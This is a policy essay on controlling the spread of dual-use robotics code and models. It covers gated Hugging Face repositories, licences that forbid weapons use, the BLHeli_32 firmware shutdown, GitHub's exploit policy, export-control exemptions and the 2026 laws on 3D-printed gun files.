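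Smith and Sandbrink suggest that when one preprint server flags a paper, the others agree not to post it until it has passed suitable peer review. There are few large servers, so a handful of organisations could make this work, and it would be simpler still in robotics, where arXiv is dominant. The drawback is that one server's mistake would keep the paper off the others too. When most of the flags on a list are wrong, the servers should share only the decisions that experts have confirmed.

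Coordination between venues can't stop authors from posting papers on their own websites. To make that less likely, someone has to influence the author before the paper is written. Letourneur, Binder and Dupont, writing about risky research in general, treat publication as the last checkpoint and favour committees of fellow scientists who follow a project from its early stages and suggest less dangerous alternatives. An author who has helped to choose a safer version has less reason to post the more dangerous one than an author who first hears of the problem in a rejection letter, when the work is finished and a rival is close to finishing similar work.

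## Gated access and removal on code and model repositories

An author can move a refused paper to a personal website, but most open robotics code and many trained models are hosted on two large platforms, GitHub and Hugging Face. Anyone can normally download a file from either platform without giving a name. An owner can restrict access by gating a repository, and the platform can take one offline.

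### How a gated repository works

Hugging Face lets dataset owners require visitors to request access, as described in its *Gated datasets* page, and handles models in much the same way. Visitors must log in and agree to share their username and email address before downloading anything. The owner can add questions about their employer, country or intended use, and boxes to tick to accept conditions. In the sample form, applicants choose "Research", "Education" or "Other" and promise not to use the data in experiments that harm people.

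By default, the site approves every request immediately. To screen applicants, an owner has to switch to manual approval and then accept or reject each person. Rejected applicants can't apply again. Access goes to individuals, so colleagues in the same laboratory have to apply separately. The owner can cut off any user without notice and download a list of everyone who applied, with their names, email addresses and the time of each request.

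Hugging Face passes applicants' answers to the owner, but nobody has to check that they are true. The owner might write to the applicant's university or might do nothing. Some owners ask for a lot of information. A Stanford laboratory that gates medical models wants details such as valid ethics training, according to its forum post *Gated Models*. The laboratory complained that it could not tell applicants what was wrong with their forms, because the site showed them only that they had been rejected.

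Hugging Face's procedure doesn't include the authentication that Righetti and Boulanin propose, which a university login or a national identity service could provide. An applicant with bad intentions can therefore hide an affiliation by naming a different university, which puts honest applicants at a disadvantage. In August 2026 hallowheart, in *Request for reconsideration of gated model access*, asked Meta to reopen a rejected application for SAM 3, a model that outlines objects in pictures and video. The applicant gave an affiliation with China's Harbin Institute of Technology and said the model was for non-commercial research on robotic manipulation. The United States has restricted exports to that university since 2020, which may explain the refusal, though hallowheart mentions no reason.

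Another rejected applicant, liangzi001, asked Meta to reconsider in *Request for reconsideration / reset of rejected SAM 3.1 access*. The user said they had filled in a public profile and put up a project page so that Meta could verify who was asking and why, and promised not to use the model for military purposes. Meta's staff would have had to judge these claims from pages the applicant had written.

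### How companies release robot models in 2026

Most of the well-known open robot models have either a light gate or none.

| Model | What it does | How people obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 (NVIDIA) | Controls humanoid robots | Download from Hugging Face or GitHub, though some versions also need the gated Cosmos model |
| Cosmos-Reason2-2B (NVIDIA) | Interprets video and plans a robot's next steps | Log in, share contact details and accept a licence |
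| SAM 3 (Meta) | Outlines objects in pictures and video | Apply to Meta, which can refuse |
| π0.5 (Physical Intelligence) | Controls robot arms | Automatic download, with no application |

In April, NVIDIA (2026) released GR00T N1.7, an open model that companies may use commercially and that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. Its component Cosmos-Reason2-2B interprets the scene and breaks the task into steps. NVIDIA gates Cosmos when offering it separately, and this can also restrict the use of other people's work. For example, deformable-bench's *GR00T N1.7*, a version trained to flatten crumpled T-shirts, contains only the developers' own weights and won't load until the user has obtained Cosmos from NVIDIA.

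The Cosmos gate can hardly be selective. NVIDIA's *Cosmos Reason2 2B* was downloaded 876,652 times in a single month this summer. Many of those downloads were probably repeats by the same machines. But even if only one in a hundred came from a new applicant, spending five minutes on each application would take about 730 hours a month, or more than four full-time jobs.

On the public page, users give their contact details and accept the licence. The page doesn't mention a statement of purpose. The licence has no clause on weapons. It requires users to follow NVIDIA's separate terms on trustworthy AI, as well as US export and sanctions law. Users may pass on the model, altered or not, if they include the agreement and the line "Built on NVIDIA Cosmos".

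People have reposted versions of NVIDIA's Cosmos-Reason2 model. apolo13x, in *Cosmos Reason2 2B GGUF*, offers a converted copy, with commands that fetch the model from apolo13x's repository instead of NVIDIA's. sasa2000, in *Cosmos-Reason2-2B Text-Only*, removed the vision part and reposted the rest with the required line. NVIDIA itself has published a version of GR00T that makes a humanoid pick up apples. The package includes the part based on Cosmos, but its page, *GR00T-N1.7-ApplePnP-V1* (2026), lists only licence terms and no request form.

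NVIDIA probably wants to know who its users are and to have a record that they accepted the licence, since a company worried about misuse would not arrange access this way. Even a stricter gate would add little security, because Cosmos is a further-trained version of Qwen3-VL, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. On NVIDIA's own robotics tests, Cosmos scored 45.5 and the Qwen model of the same size scored 42.1, so a refused applicant could use Qwen and lose little on those tasks. The gap was wider for driving (57.4 against 42.7) and for warehouse scenes (64.1 against 36.6).

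Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, doesn't restrict access to its π0.5 model. The company's software downloads the weights from public storage the first time someone runs it. Users repost models for convenience long before anyone needs to evade a restriction. One user, for example, made a copy called *pi0.5 base* because the company hadn't published the weights in a popular file format.

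### What gene-synthesis companies check

Righetti and Boulanin's precedent for gating, the screening of synthetic DNA orders, is stronger than anything on these platforms. When a laboratory orders DNA, a company that screens orders compares the requested sequence with those of dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins. It also checks the customer, for instance whether the institution exists, whether the delivery address belongs to it, and whether the order fits its work. If something looks wrong, staff ask for more evidence or refuse to make the DNA.

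Staff use the sequence check to decide which customers to examine more closely. Most orders are harmless, so the company can spend its time on the few that aren't. Without a list of dangerous items to check requests against, the owner of a robotics repository would have to scrutinize everyone equally or decide in advance that the whole repository was dangerous.

The DNA companies also ship a physical product, so a customer using a false name still needs a plausible address, and the money from each order can pay for screening. Copying the DNA after it arrives takes a laboratory and some skill, whereas copying a flight controller's code takes one command. The volunteers who maintain that code have no sales revenue to pay a reviewer.

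Even with these advantages, DNA order screening has performed poorly when tested. Edison, Toner and Esvelt, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 flu virus from 38 companies, and 36 shipped them. A determined buyer with a credible institution behind the order could evidently get through. So the fact that customer screening is common in the industry is not much evidence that it stops people.

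### After the download

Gated access controls only the first transfer of a file. In February 2023 Meta released its first LLaMA language model to researchers who applied for it, and about a week later someone posted the weights on the forum 4chan for anyone to download. One approved person was enough to make this possible, even if Meta had judged most applicants correctly.

The risk of a leak grows quickly with the number of users. If each approved user has a one-in-a-thousand chance of posting a copy, and they act independently, the chance that at least one of *n* users does so is

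chance of a leak = 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

If each approved user independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the material, the chance of at least one leak is about 5 percent with 50 users, 63 percent with 1,000, and over 99 percent with 5,000. The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, but with any similar figure, material behind a gate that admits most of a large research field will eventually leak.

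People can copy released weights, which the Centre for Future Generations describes as having "no undo button", and can also alter them. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face hosts thousands of versions of open models from which users have removed every safeguard. They suggest that developers might one day give some weights only to verified users and for approved purposes, but concede that such a system would need careful new design.

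Open-source code is also hard to withdraw once it has been published. Anyone may fork a project, which means copying it and developing the copy separately. Cloning a project from GitHub usually downloads its full history too, so complete earlier versions remain on other people's computers after a maintainer makes the official repository private. Restricting access to ArduPilot or Betaflight would mostly inconvenience people who wanted the latest bug fixes.

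Gating is more promising for new, specialised work with few plausible users. Researchers who finish a swarming package could properly check thirty laboratories they know, share it with them, and expect it to stay private for some time. They would also have a list of people to ask if a similar program turned up in a weapon. But fewer researchers would get the package, and a student at an unknown university would have more trouble getting it than a well-connected group.

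### Licences that forbid weapons

Some owners try to control what people do after the download by writing an end-use restriction, such as a ban on use in weapons, into the licence. Such a licence can't be open source in the usual sense, because the Open Source Definition, which the Open Source Initiative has maintained since 1998, forbids discrimination against persons, groups or any "field of endeavor", whatever the reason. The same rule stops an open-source licence from excluding abortion clinics, oil companies or the police. Many programmers think that developers could not share code widely if every project had its own list of forbidden users.

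The rule matters in practice because existing projects depend on it. ArduPilot's licence, for example, does not let anyone who passes the program on add restrictions. The project's developers accept rules of their own, but to forbid weapons in the licence, the project would need every copyright holder to agree, or would have to replace the contributions of those who did not. The old version would remain available on the old terms.

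At a law conference in 2013, Diana Cooper, then a law student at the University of Ottawa, proposed an Ethical Robot License. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) summarises her draft, which would have barred users from turning a robot into a weapon, giving it the ability to defend itself, or using it for some kinds of police work, including surveillance and interrogation. Users would also have had to register their modified robots in a central database and keep the entries up to date. Brad Templeton, a panellist, pointed out that open-source communities value the freedom to share, modify and use technology. Cooper accepted that the licence couldn't physically prevent misuse.

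The proposed database would have shown who was building what, but it depended on the cooperation of the people the licence was meant to restrain, and a militia, for example, wouldn't register its robot.

Responsible-AI licences, which became popular around 2022 with the language model BLOOM and the image generator Stable Diffusion, are the best-developed attempt so far to restrict how shared models are used. They let people use, alter and share a model except for a list of harmful purposes. Anyone who passes the model on must attach the same list, so the restrictions still legally apply to a fork. But someone has to discover a breach and identify who is responsible, and normally only the rights holder can then take action.

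Meta's terms for Llama forbade military use, but researchers linked to the Chinese military built a tool on the model anyway. In November 2024 Meta called this unauthorised, and a few days later it announced that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama. Meta was within its rights to make an exception, but whether military use was allowed now depended on whose military it was.

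Boston Dynamics has better means of enforcement than a publisher of source code does, because its customers own expensive machines that need continuing support. Its terms of sale forbid buyers to turn its robots into weapons or use them to harm or intimidate people. When the art collective MSCHF mounted a paintball gun on a Spot robot in 2021 and let strangers steer it over the internet, the company condemned the project. It also said that breaching its terms would void the warranty and end updates, servicing and repairs.

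Righetti and Boulanin would like individuals and research groups to copy such terms. A university laboratory could realistically enforce some of them against a company in its own country. Large companies employ lawyers to read licences and often avoid software with an unclear one. A laboratory could also send GitHub a copyright complaint about a fork that broke the terms, which is much cheaper than a lawsuit. The laboratory would have no practical remedy against a foreign army or an armed group. End-use licences therefore mainly restrain organisations that care about their legal position, which may be enough to keep a civilian robot maker out of the weapons business.

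### The shutdown of BLHeli_32

The Norwegian company BLHeli AS had far more control over its software than a licence or login page gives, and it used that control. Every drone of the kind common in Ukraine has electronic speed controllers, circuits that connect the flight computer to the motors. Flight software such as Betaflight or ArduPilot sets how fast a motor should turn, and the controller's built-in software, or firmware, makes the motor turn at that speed. In 2024 the company's BLHeli_32 was the dominant firmware for first-person-view drones. It was closed, and manufacturers had to buy licences, as DroneTrest's *Important Update* explained to customers. The company's server also had to authorise each firmware update, so a copy of the update file was useless without that authorisation.

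The company behind the BLHeli_32 firmware closed in June 2024. Its lawyer had written to customers, and according to Hackaday's *The End Of BLHeli_32*, the company cited illegal use of the firmware by sanctioned countries like Russia for purposes such as warfare. Liang, who writes guides for drone pilots, added in *The End of BLHeli_32 and The Future of ESC Firmware* that Norway's strict export rules, based on those of the European Union, had made it hard for the company to continue. Liang also found that anyone who tried to update the firmware now got a message saying the server was down for maintenance.

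Drones that already had the firmware flew as before, and their owners could still change the settings. But losing access to updates caused a safety problem. ArduPilot's *BLHeli32,AM32, and BLHeli_S ESCs* warns of a bug that can start a motor unexpectedly, and tells users to avoid it by installing the final version of the firmware. Some people still had older versions when the server went down. One reader of Liang's article asked whether closing the server before everyone had updated was dangerous. The developer said that June that he was working hard to bring it back, but it is unclear whether he did.

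Liang, Hackaday and DroneTrest all pointed users to AM32, an open-source firmware that does much the same job as BLHeli_32. ArduPilot's developers were in touch with the AM32 team almost immediately, according to the forum thread *Blheli32 is no more, servers are down, flashing is disabled*. By the end of 2024 AM32 also worked with DroneCAN, which lets a drone's components exchange data over a shared cable. In *AM 32 Firmware and PX4*, a drone builder reported that a manufacturer had switched to AM32 because BLHeli was no longer viable. ArduPilot's documentation now describes AM32 as matching BLHeli_32's features, still developing, and expected to replace the closed firmware.

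Lumenier, an American manufacturer, sells a controller that runs the open AM32 firmware and advertises it as meeting the National Defense Authorization Act, the American defence law that restricts government purchases of Chinese drone parts. Open firmware is thus also used in products suitable for American government buyers.

Not every manufacturer changed. In *The end of BLHeli_32 and impacts on X-cross ESCs*, a customer of the controller maker Flycolor reported that Flycolor was putting old test firmware on new boards and had supplied an offline version of the settings program. This let Flycolor keep selling BLHeli_32 controllers without the server run by the company behind BLHeli_32.

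Nobody seems to have measured the shutdown's effect on Russian drone production. It was probably small, because existing controllers kept working, a free replacement was available, and Russian developers already had experience modifying open drone software. *How software modifications affects drone warfare*, from the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences, describes how they changed it to resist Ukrainian jamming. Some drone builders guessed that the company couldn't have cut off Russia alone, because it sold licences to manufacturers in China and couldn't control where their products went. NVIDIA also has difficulty controlling where its Jetson modules end up.

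The shutdown may still have protected the company legally. A commenter on Hackaday's article pointed out that although it was too late to take the firmware away from Russia, the company could still be taken to court for breaching sanctions. Closing reduced that risk for BLHeli AS. But it also made it harder, in one respect, to keep drone technology from an army, because the market moved from firmware whose owner could refuse customers to firmware that nobody can withhold.

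### GitHub and the Exchange code

Platforms can remove material against its author's wishes, and the best-known case on GitHub comes from computer security. In early March 2021 Microsoft published urgent fixes for flaws in Exchange, its email server software. Attackers were already using the flaws to break into organisations around the world. About a week later Nguyen Jang, a security researcher in Vietnam, posted code on GitHub that demonstrated the attack. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, took the code down within hours.

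Security researchers publish such demonstrations, known as proofs of concept, so that others can test their own systems and understand the flaw. According to TechRadar's *GitHub reveals cunning plan to identify malware and exploits hosted on platform*, many angry researchers alleged that GitHub had acted for its parent company, Microsoft, while GitHub maintained that its policies already forbade proofs of concept for flaws under active attack. Dave Kennedy, who runs a security firm, objected that Microsoft had fixed the flaw in its own product and then removed a researcher's code that exploited it. Marcus Hutchins, another researcher, replied that tens of thousands of servers still lacked the fix and that publishing a working attack then was reckless.

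Both had a point, and outsiders couldn't determine GitHub's motive. GitHub might have removed the same code if the flaw had been in a competitor's product, but it had no clear public standard that would have let anyone check. In late April the company tried to supply one. *A call for feedback on our policies around exploits and malware* (Hanley, 2021), by GitHub's chief security officer, invited comments on a draft until 1 June. One commenter objected that the draft let GitHub decide what "causing harm" meant, since one person might apply the phrase to a single demonstration and another to a whole toolkit that professionals use every day.

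GitHub published the final version on 4 June. *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021) said that the company had made key changes in response to feedback and now explicitly permitted dual-use security research. GitHub kept the power to act during active, widespread abuse. In such cases it might put the material behind an authentication barrier, and would disable or remove it only as a last resort, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub updates policy to remove exploit* (2021). GitHub would contact the owners where possible, and they could appeal.

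That policy still applies in substance. GitHub allows material for research into malware and security flaws but forbids people to use the platform "in direct support of unlawful attacks that cause technical harms", for example by delivering malicious programs from a repository or running an attack through one. The researchers won a clearer presumption in favour of publication and a milder first response, but GitHub can still restrict code like Jang's, because attackers were actively and widely using the flaws when he posted it.

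GitHub's policy would probably protect the code in a drone repository. Its definition of technical harm covers physical damage only where the material had no dual-use purpose before the abuse, and flight-control software such as Betaflight has one. The clause about active, widespread abuse is less reassuring for maintainers. If GitHub decided that the use of attack drones in Ukraine was abuse of this kind, it could require people to log in before downloading Betaflight. But it would first have to decide that Ukrainian soldiers were abusing the software, and a login requirement would not stop either army from using it.

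The precedent also has a limit that favours restriction. Publishing a software flaw helps defenders because they can fix it and stop the attack from working on their machines. A method for coordinating forty drones has no such fix, so although people who build drone defences can study it, attackers can go on using it.

### Hugging Face and GPT-4chan

Hugging Face faced its first widely noticed removal dispute in June 2022. Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher with a large YouTube audience, had fine-tuned an open language model on more than three years of posts from 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board, which is notorious for racism. He then used the model to run bots that posted tens of thousands of messages on the same board without telling users that a machine had written them. He also uploaded the model, GPT-4chan, to Hugging Face.

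Hugging Face at first kept the model available but switched off the box that let visitors try it on the page. It then gated the model and, within days, disabled access altogether. By then people had downloaded the model more than a thousand times, and copies remained available elsewhere. Clément Delangue, the company's chief executive, said he thought the experiment on 4chan was a bad idea and that the company would probably have tried to talk Kilcher out of it.

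Kilcher's defenders argued that researchers could use a model of hateful speech to study or detect it. Kilcher also pointed out that the model scored better than larger models on a standard test of truthfulness, though this may reflect the test's limitations more than the model's quality. His critics, who included many academic researchers, objected most strongly to the bots, because Kilcher had exposed people to hateful text without their knowledge and without ethical review. Disabling the download could not undo that exposure, but it stopped Hugging Face from helping others repeat the experiment and showed users that the company would act even when no law required it to.

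Gating was a poor compromise in this case. A form could have asked applicants whether they planned to run bots on a forum, but Hugging Face had no way of checking their answers, so a troll could easily have lied. Disabling the model was at least a clear decision, though it also shut out researchers.

Hugging Face now has a general content policy that forbids material such as harassment and incitement to violence, and it can restrict or remove repositories that break the rules. It leaves most decisions about who may use a gated model to the model's owner. In the forum thread *Unable to access Llama 3.3 despite attaining it through Llama.com*, a user told a rejected applicant that the company does not intervene in principle. Hugging Face also hosts thousands of models with their safeguards removed, which suggests that it doesn't treat the mere possibility of harmful output as a reason to take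 a model down.

Hugging Face's staff would have less evidence about a dangerous robot model than they had about Kilcher's. Kilcher had shown his bots at work in a public video, so nobody disputed what the model had done or who had used it. After a drone strike like the one in Zaporizhzhia, the staff would have to rely on investigators to identify the model on board.

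## Export controls and other government limits on publication

A hosting platform can take a file down, but only a government can fine or imprison someone who passes on a copy. The laws most likely to affect a roboticist are export controls, which cover software and know-how as well as physical goods. Most open robotics falls outside them because American and European rules exempt material that anyone may obtain and pass on. A project that restricts its code for safety reasons may lose that exemption.

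### How export law reaches a laboratory

Export controls start from lists of goods and technologies that groups of countries agree to monitor. Each country then writes the entries into its own law. The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and dual-use goods, and the Missile Technology Control Regime covers missiles and drones that could deliver weapons of mass destruction. An entry usually describes a product by its performance, such as how far a drone can fly, and companion entries cover software and technical information for developing, making or using it. Sending a listed item to certain destinations requires a licence.

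In the United States, the State Department controls exports of military items, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of dual-use items under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Exporters can normally send a program that is not on the control list abroad without a licence, unless it is going to an embargoed country or a blacklisted organisation, or is for certain forbidden uses. The EU controls dual-use items under a single regulation, 2021/821, which national authorities enforce. Its "catch-all" clauses can require a licence for an unlisted program, for example when the exporter knows that it is for military use in a country under an arms embargo.

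The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2021/1700* (2021) explains to researchers that, under EU law, making software available electronically to someone outside the Union counts as an export. US law also treats showing controlled source code to a foreign national inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's country, unless the person has permanent residence or a protected status such as asylum. BIS applies the same principle abroad when someone in one foreign country shows the code to a citizen of another. EU law has no general equivalent to these rules, although its rules on technical assistance can cover foreign visitors.

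### The conviction of J. Reece Roth

J. Reece Roth, an emeritus professor at the University of Tennessee, went to prison for this kind of transfer. He studied plasma actuators, which electrify the air along a wing so an aircraft can steer with fewer moving parts. The US Air Force wanted them for drones and hired a small company, Atmospheric Glow Technologies, which made Roth a subcontractor. He let two graduate students, one Chinese and one Iranian, work with the project's technical data, and he took project documents on a trip to China. The university's export-control officer had warned him about the rules.

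A jury convicted Roth in 2008, and a judge sentenced him to four years the next summer. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction in *United States v. Roth* (2011). The court held that prosecutors had to prove he knew he was breaking the law, but not that he knew the data were on the State Department's list.

Roth couldn't rely on the exemption for open university research because the Air Force project restricted its data. His offence was not publication, and a roboticist who posts everything is in a very different position. One who accepts defence money with similar conditions is much closer to Roth's position, even if the work feels like ordinary academic research and the students were chosen only because they were the best people available.

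### What the exemptions cover

The American rule, eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, treats unclassified software or technology as published when it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". This includes material posted on a public website or presented at an open conference. Authors may also send unpublished manuscripts, datasets and algorithms to co-authors, journal editors or other researchers, provided they intend to make the material public if a journal or conference accepts it.

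Commerce explained this wording in the Federal Register's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016). Copyright is not a disqualifying restriction, so a program under an ordinary open-source licence can still qualify for the exemption. One commenter called internet posting a "loophole" because a site might be obscure and the file might stay up only briefly, but Commerce confirmed the exemption. An author can therefore end Commerce's control over a program by publishing it.

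The Linux Foundation's *The EAR and Open Source Software* applies the same reasoning to source code, compiled programs and hardware design files. On that reading, ArduPilot, ROS and a set of public drawings for a robot arm are all outside the American dual-use rules, even if armies use them. For military items, however, the State Department has taken the view that an author needs its approval before putting controlled data online.

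A second American exemption covers unpublished work. The Code of Federal Regulations' *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* (2024) excludes the results of fundamental research from the EAR if the researchers intend to publish them. Applied engineering can qualify. The exemption doesn't cover controlled material that others supply for the project, such as a sensor maker's confidential software.

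The EU exempts technology and software "in the public domain", which it defines in nearly the same words as the American test, and copyright restrictions again make no difference. Its research exemption is narrower, covering only "basic scientific research", which means work done mainly to learn fundamental principles and not primarily directed at a practical aim. Much of robotics has a practical aim, so European roboticists depend more on the public-domain exemption. That exemption covers what someone has already made available, and it has no counterpart to the American provision for manuscripts. This can matter a great deal, as when the Dutch government demanded an export licence before the H5N1 paper could go to *Science*.

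### The same code shared in three ways

Suppose a laboratory in Ohio writes a program that lets a small drone navigate by matching its camera picture to stored images of the ground, and an entry on the Commerce Department's dual-use list describes the program. Most drone code would match no entry and would be much less likely to need a licence, but the same reasoning would apply.

If the laboratory posts the code on GitHub for anyone to copy, the code is published and the EAR no longer apply to it. A colleague in Turkey, a foreign student in the laboratory and an arms company may all download it.

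If the laboratory instead emails the code to the colleague in Turkey, that is an export. The laboratory needs no licence if the program comes from fundamental research that it plans to publish. If it has decided to withhold the code for safety, as Swift's developers did, its position is weaker. It could argue that its researchers are still free to publish, and that Commerce treats research as intended for publication to the extent that researchers have that freedom. But this argument is awkward when the laboratory has announced that it will not release the program.

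The third option is a gate, and its legal effect depends on how the gate works.

| How the laboratory shares the code | Under the US dual-use rules | Under the EU rules, for a European laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Posts it for anyone | Exempt | Exempt |
| Emails it abroad, with a plan to publish | Exempt if it results from fundamental research | An export, unless it is basic scientific research |
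| Emails it abroad, with no plan to publish | An export that may need a licence | An export that may need a licence |
| Gates it, but admits everyone and allows reposting | Probably exempt | Probably exempt |
| Gates it, vets applicants and forbids reposting | Probably an export at each foreign download | Probably an export at each download from outside the EU |

### Whether a gate costs a project its exemption

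No official guidance seems to address gated repositories directly, so the last two rows rest on rules written for other situations. Some of these rules suggest that material behind a light gate can still count as published. Commerce's definition of "published" includes subscriptions available to anyone who wants one. BIS's *Encryption items not subject to the EAR* lists free apps posted online as a common example of publicly available software, although people usually need an account to download an app. A repository that requires an email address but admits everyone seems much the same.

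Vetting is harder to reconcile with these rules. An older set of official answers, the Code of Federal Regulations' *15 C.F.R. Supplement No. 1 to Part 734*, accepted that a conference could charge a registration fee and still be "open" if the fee was reasonably related to costs and reflected an intention that all interested and technically qualified people could attend. Vetting that admitted every competent roboticist might resemble such a conference. But the vetting that Righetti and Boulanin propose would also turn people away because of who they are or what they plan to do, and the guidance does not extend to that. A rule against reposting would restrict further dissemination, and the American and European definitions both exclude material restricted in that way.

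The European wording is slightly looser, because it does not say that the material must be available *to the public*. A laboratory in Delft that vets applicants but lets them repost its code might argue that the code is exempt. The vetting would add almost no security, since the first approved user could put the code on GitHub.

End-use restrictions in a licence raise a similar doubt about whether the exemption applies. It probably still applies if the licence forbids fitting weapons, because that clause rests on copyright and limits what people do with the program, not whether they may share it. A clause forbidding users to pass the program to any armed force would be harder to reconcile with the exemption, because it restricts sharing.

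A laboratory that loses the exemption must determine which downloads, if any, need a licence. It has to work out whether a list entry describes its program, then check each applicant's country and name, and sometimes the intended use. In the United States, it must also consider the citizenship of people who are already in the country, which Hugging Face's standard form doesn't request. Wilful violations can bring up to 20 years in prison. A laboratory that limits its program to thirty vetted users for safety therefore takes on legal duties that it would have avoided by releasing the program to everyone.

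Governments could remove this incentive by exempting vetted sharing of research code, or by granting a general licence for it on stated conditions. The rules for certain encryption products offer a partial model, since BIS requires an access-control system as one of the precautions for transfers over the internet. Until something similar exists for robotics, a project planning a strict gate should first ask BIS or its national authority for a classification. If no list entry describes the code, the gate will add little more than some paperwork.

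### The dispute over 3D-printed gun files

American dual-use law stops controlling material once it is published, with two exceptions. One covers some encryption software. Under a rule that survives from the 1990s, a printed book of encryption source code is exempt from control, but the same code in electronic form may not be. The other exception covers certain files for making guns, and is the closest precedent for restricting files that a machine turns into a weapon.

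In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas company founded by Cody Wilson, posted files for 3D-printing the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol. Within days the State Department told the company to take them down, because posting them might amount to exporting military technical data without a licence. People had already downloaded the files about 100,000 times, and copies remained on other sites.

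The company complied, then sued in 2015, claiming a violation of its freedom of speech. A federal judge in Texas refused to suspend the department's restrictions while the case continued, and an appeals court upheld that decision by two votes to one. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2018 (Certpool, *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Department of State, et al*). The government nevertheless settled that summer, agreeing to let the company publish and to pay nearly $40,000 of its costs. *Defense Distributed v. Platkin*, an account by the company's co-plaintiff, the Second Amendment Foundation, describes the files published afterwards as licensed by the State Department.

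A group of states sued to stop this, and on 31 July 2018 a federal judge in Seattle blocked the permission. In January 2020 the government tried another route by moving control of many ordinary firearms from the State Department to Commerce, in BIS's *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (2020). Under Commerce's usual rules, anyone could have freed the gun files from control by posting them, so Commerce wrote an exception to keep them controlled. Another judge on the same Seattle court blocked the transfer of the files anyway. An appeals court overturned that order in April 2021 because Congress had barred courts from reviewing such decisions, and the transfer took full effect on 26 May, according to the Federal Register (2021).

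Commerce's exception applies only to software or technology for producing a firearm, or its frame or receiver, that someone has posted online in a form "ready for insertion" into a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool. A design that still needs conversion may fall outside the exception. Because it is an export rule, it also doesn't stop Americans from sending files to each other within the country.

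A rule of this kind would be difficult to write for robotics. A file that prints a pistol frame has one obvious product, but software that stabilises a drone works equally well for filming a wedding and dropping a grenade. Commerce could write a narrower rule, such as one covering finished programs that pick out people and steer a drone into them. Few researchers publish such programs, so the rule would be easy to defend, but it would leave out ArduPilot, Betaflight and nearly all the other disputed material.

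### New Jersey's law and the question of speech

New Jersey went further than the federal government. In July 2018 its attorney general ordered Defense Distributed to stop supplying its files to the state's residents, and the company took the files offline and mailed them to customers on USB drives instead. That November the state made it a crime to distribute digital instructions for printing a gun or gun parts to anyone in New Jersey who is not a registered or licensed manufacturer. The law explicitly covers computer-aided design files, so it applies to material that the federal exception may miss.

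The company, which had set out to put these files on the open internet, resumed online distribution in 2020 but now screens visitors. It excludes everyone outside the United States and people in New Jersey who lack a federal firearms licence.

Defense Distributed's challenge to the New Jersey law failed in February 2026. Judge Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, wrote for a unanimous federal appeals court that the First Amendment's protection of speech can cover computer code but not "purely functional code". To decide whether code is protected, a court must consider the kind of code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom and why, and what, if anything, the code communicates. The judges did not apply this test to the gun files because the company's complaint listed file types without explaining what the files did or expressed. The company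 had turned down an earlier chance to add those facts.

The judges never decided whether a properly described gun file is speech, so Everytown Law, a gun-control group's legal arm, overstates the ruling when it says the ruling confirms that the Constitution allows states to restrict such files. The court refused to rehear the case in April, Knapp (2026) reported in *Third Circuit won’t revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*. In August, Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more". The justices directed New Jersey to respond, according to Edwards (2026) in *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*.

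The appeals court's test binds federal trial courts in Pennsylvania, home of Carnegie Mellon University's large robotics institute, and in New Jersey and Delaware. A laboratory in one of these states that posts readable source code alongside a paper would have a good argument that it is communicating with other researchers. Compiled firmware would be harder to defend, because hardly anyone learns anything from reading it. The legal status of trained models is even less clear. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, doubts that the question is settled but argues that any licensing scheme for weights should include free-speech safeguards.

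The law can restrict code even when it counts as speech. In 2001 another appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld a ban on distributing it, because the ban targeted what the program did.

### State laws on files and printers

New York adopted a broader law in May 2026. It bans selling or distributing digital gun files, and bans possessing them with intent to make guns without a manufacturer's licence, according to The Reload's *New York Bans Digital Gun Files, Aims at 3D-Printers Capable of Using Them* (2026). The law will also require new 3D printers to block the printing of gun parts. California has since enacted its own printer requirement. Morales (2026) reported in *California bill requiring 3D printers to block firearm printing becomes law* that it exempts existing machines and depends on a technical standard that the standards body ASTM has not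 yet written.

Software would compare each design with a library of gun parts and refuse close matches. ABC News' *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (2026) reported that New York's requirement would start in 2029, or later if an expert group finds that the technology isn't ready. A company that sells shape-matching software told reporters that its method is mature. The head of the Association of 3D Printing, which supports the legislation, said "it's not going to work", because criminals will alter their designs or print elsewhere. American authorities received nearly 27,500 privately made guns recovered from crimes in 2023, up from about 1,600 in 2017, but the figures don't show how many were 3D-printed.

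These printer laws may affect robotics more than the laws on files do. Laboratories routinely print brackets, housings and gears, and Udinmwen (2026), in *California’s new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology*, warns that the blocking software could mistake ordinary machine parts for gun components. New York exempts buyers with firearms-industry licences, but robotics laboratories would not normally have them. In *Don’t Repeat NY’s 3D Printing Blunder*, written for the digital-rights group EFF, Mir (2026) calls the mandate surveillance and censorship. The burden could be small if the software reports nothing and makes few mistakes, but nobody can tell until the standards exist.

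### What governments did about open models in 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told the AI company Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. Lawfare called this the first American use of export controls on an AI model rather than on chips. The order was an "is informed" letter, in which officials tell a particular company that a licence requirement applies to it. The Harvard Law Review considers it unsettled whether an AI company exports anything when its model answers a question from abroad.

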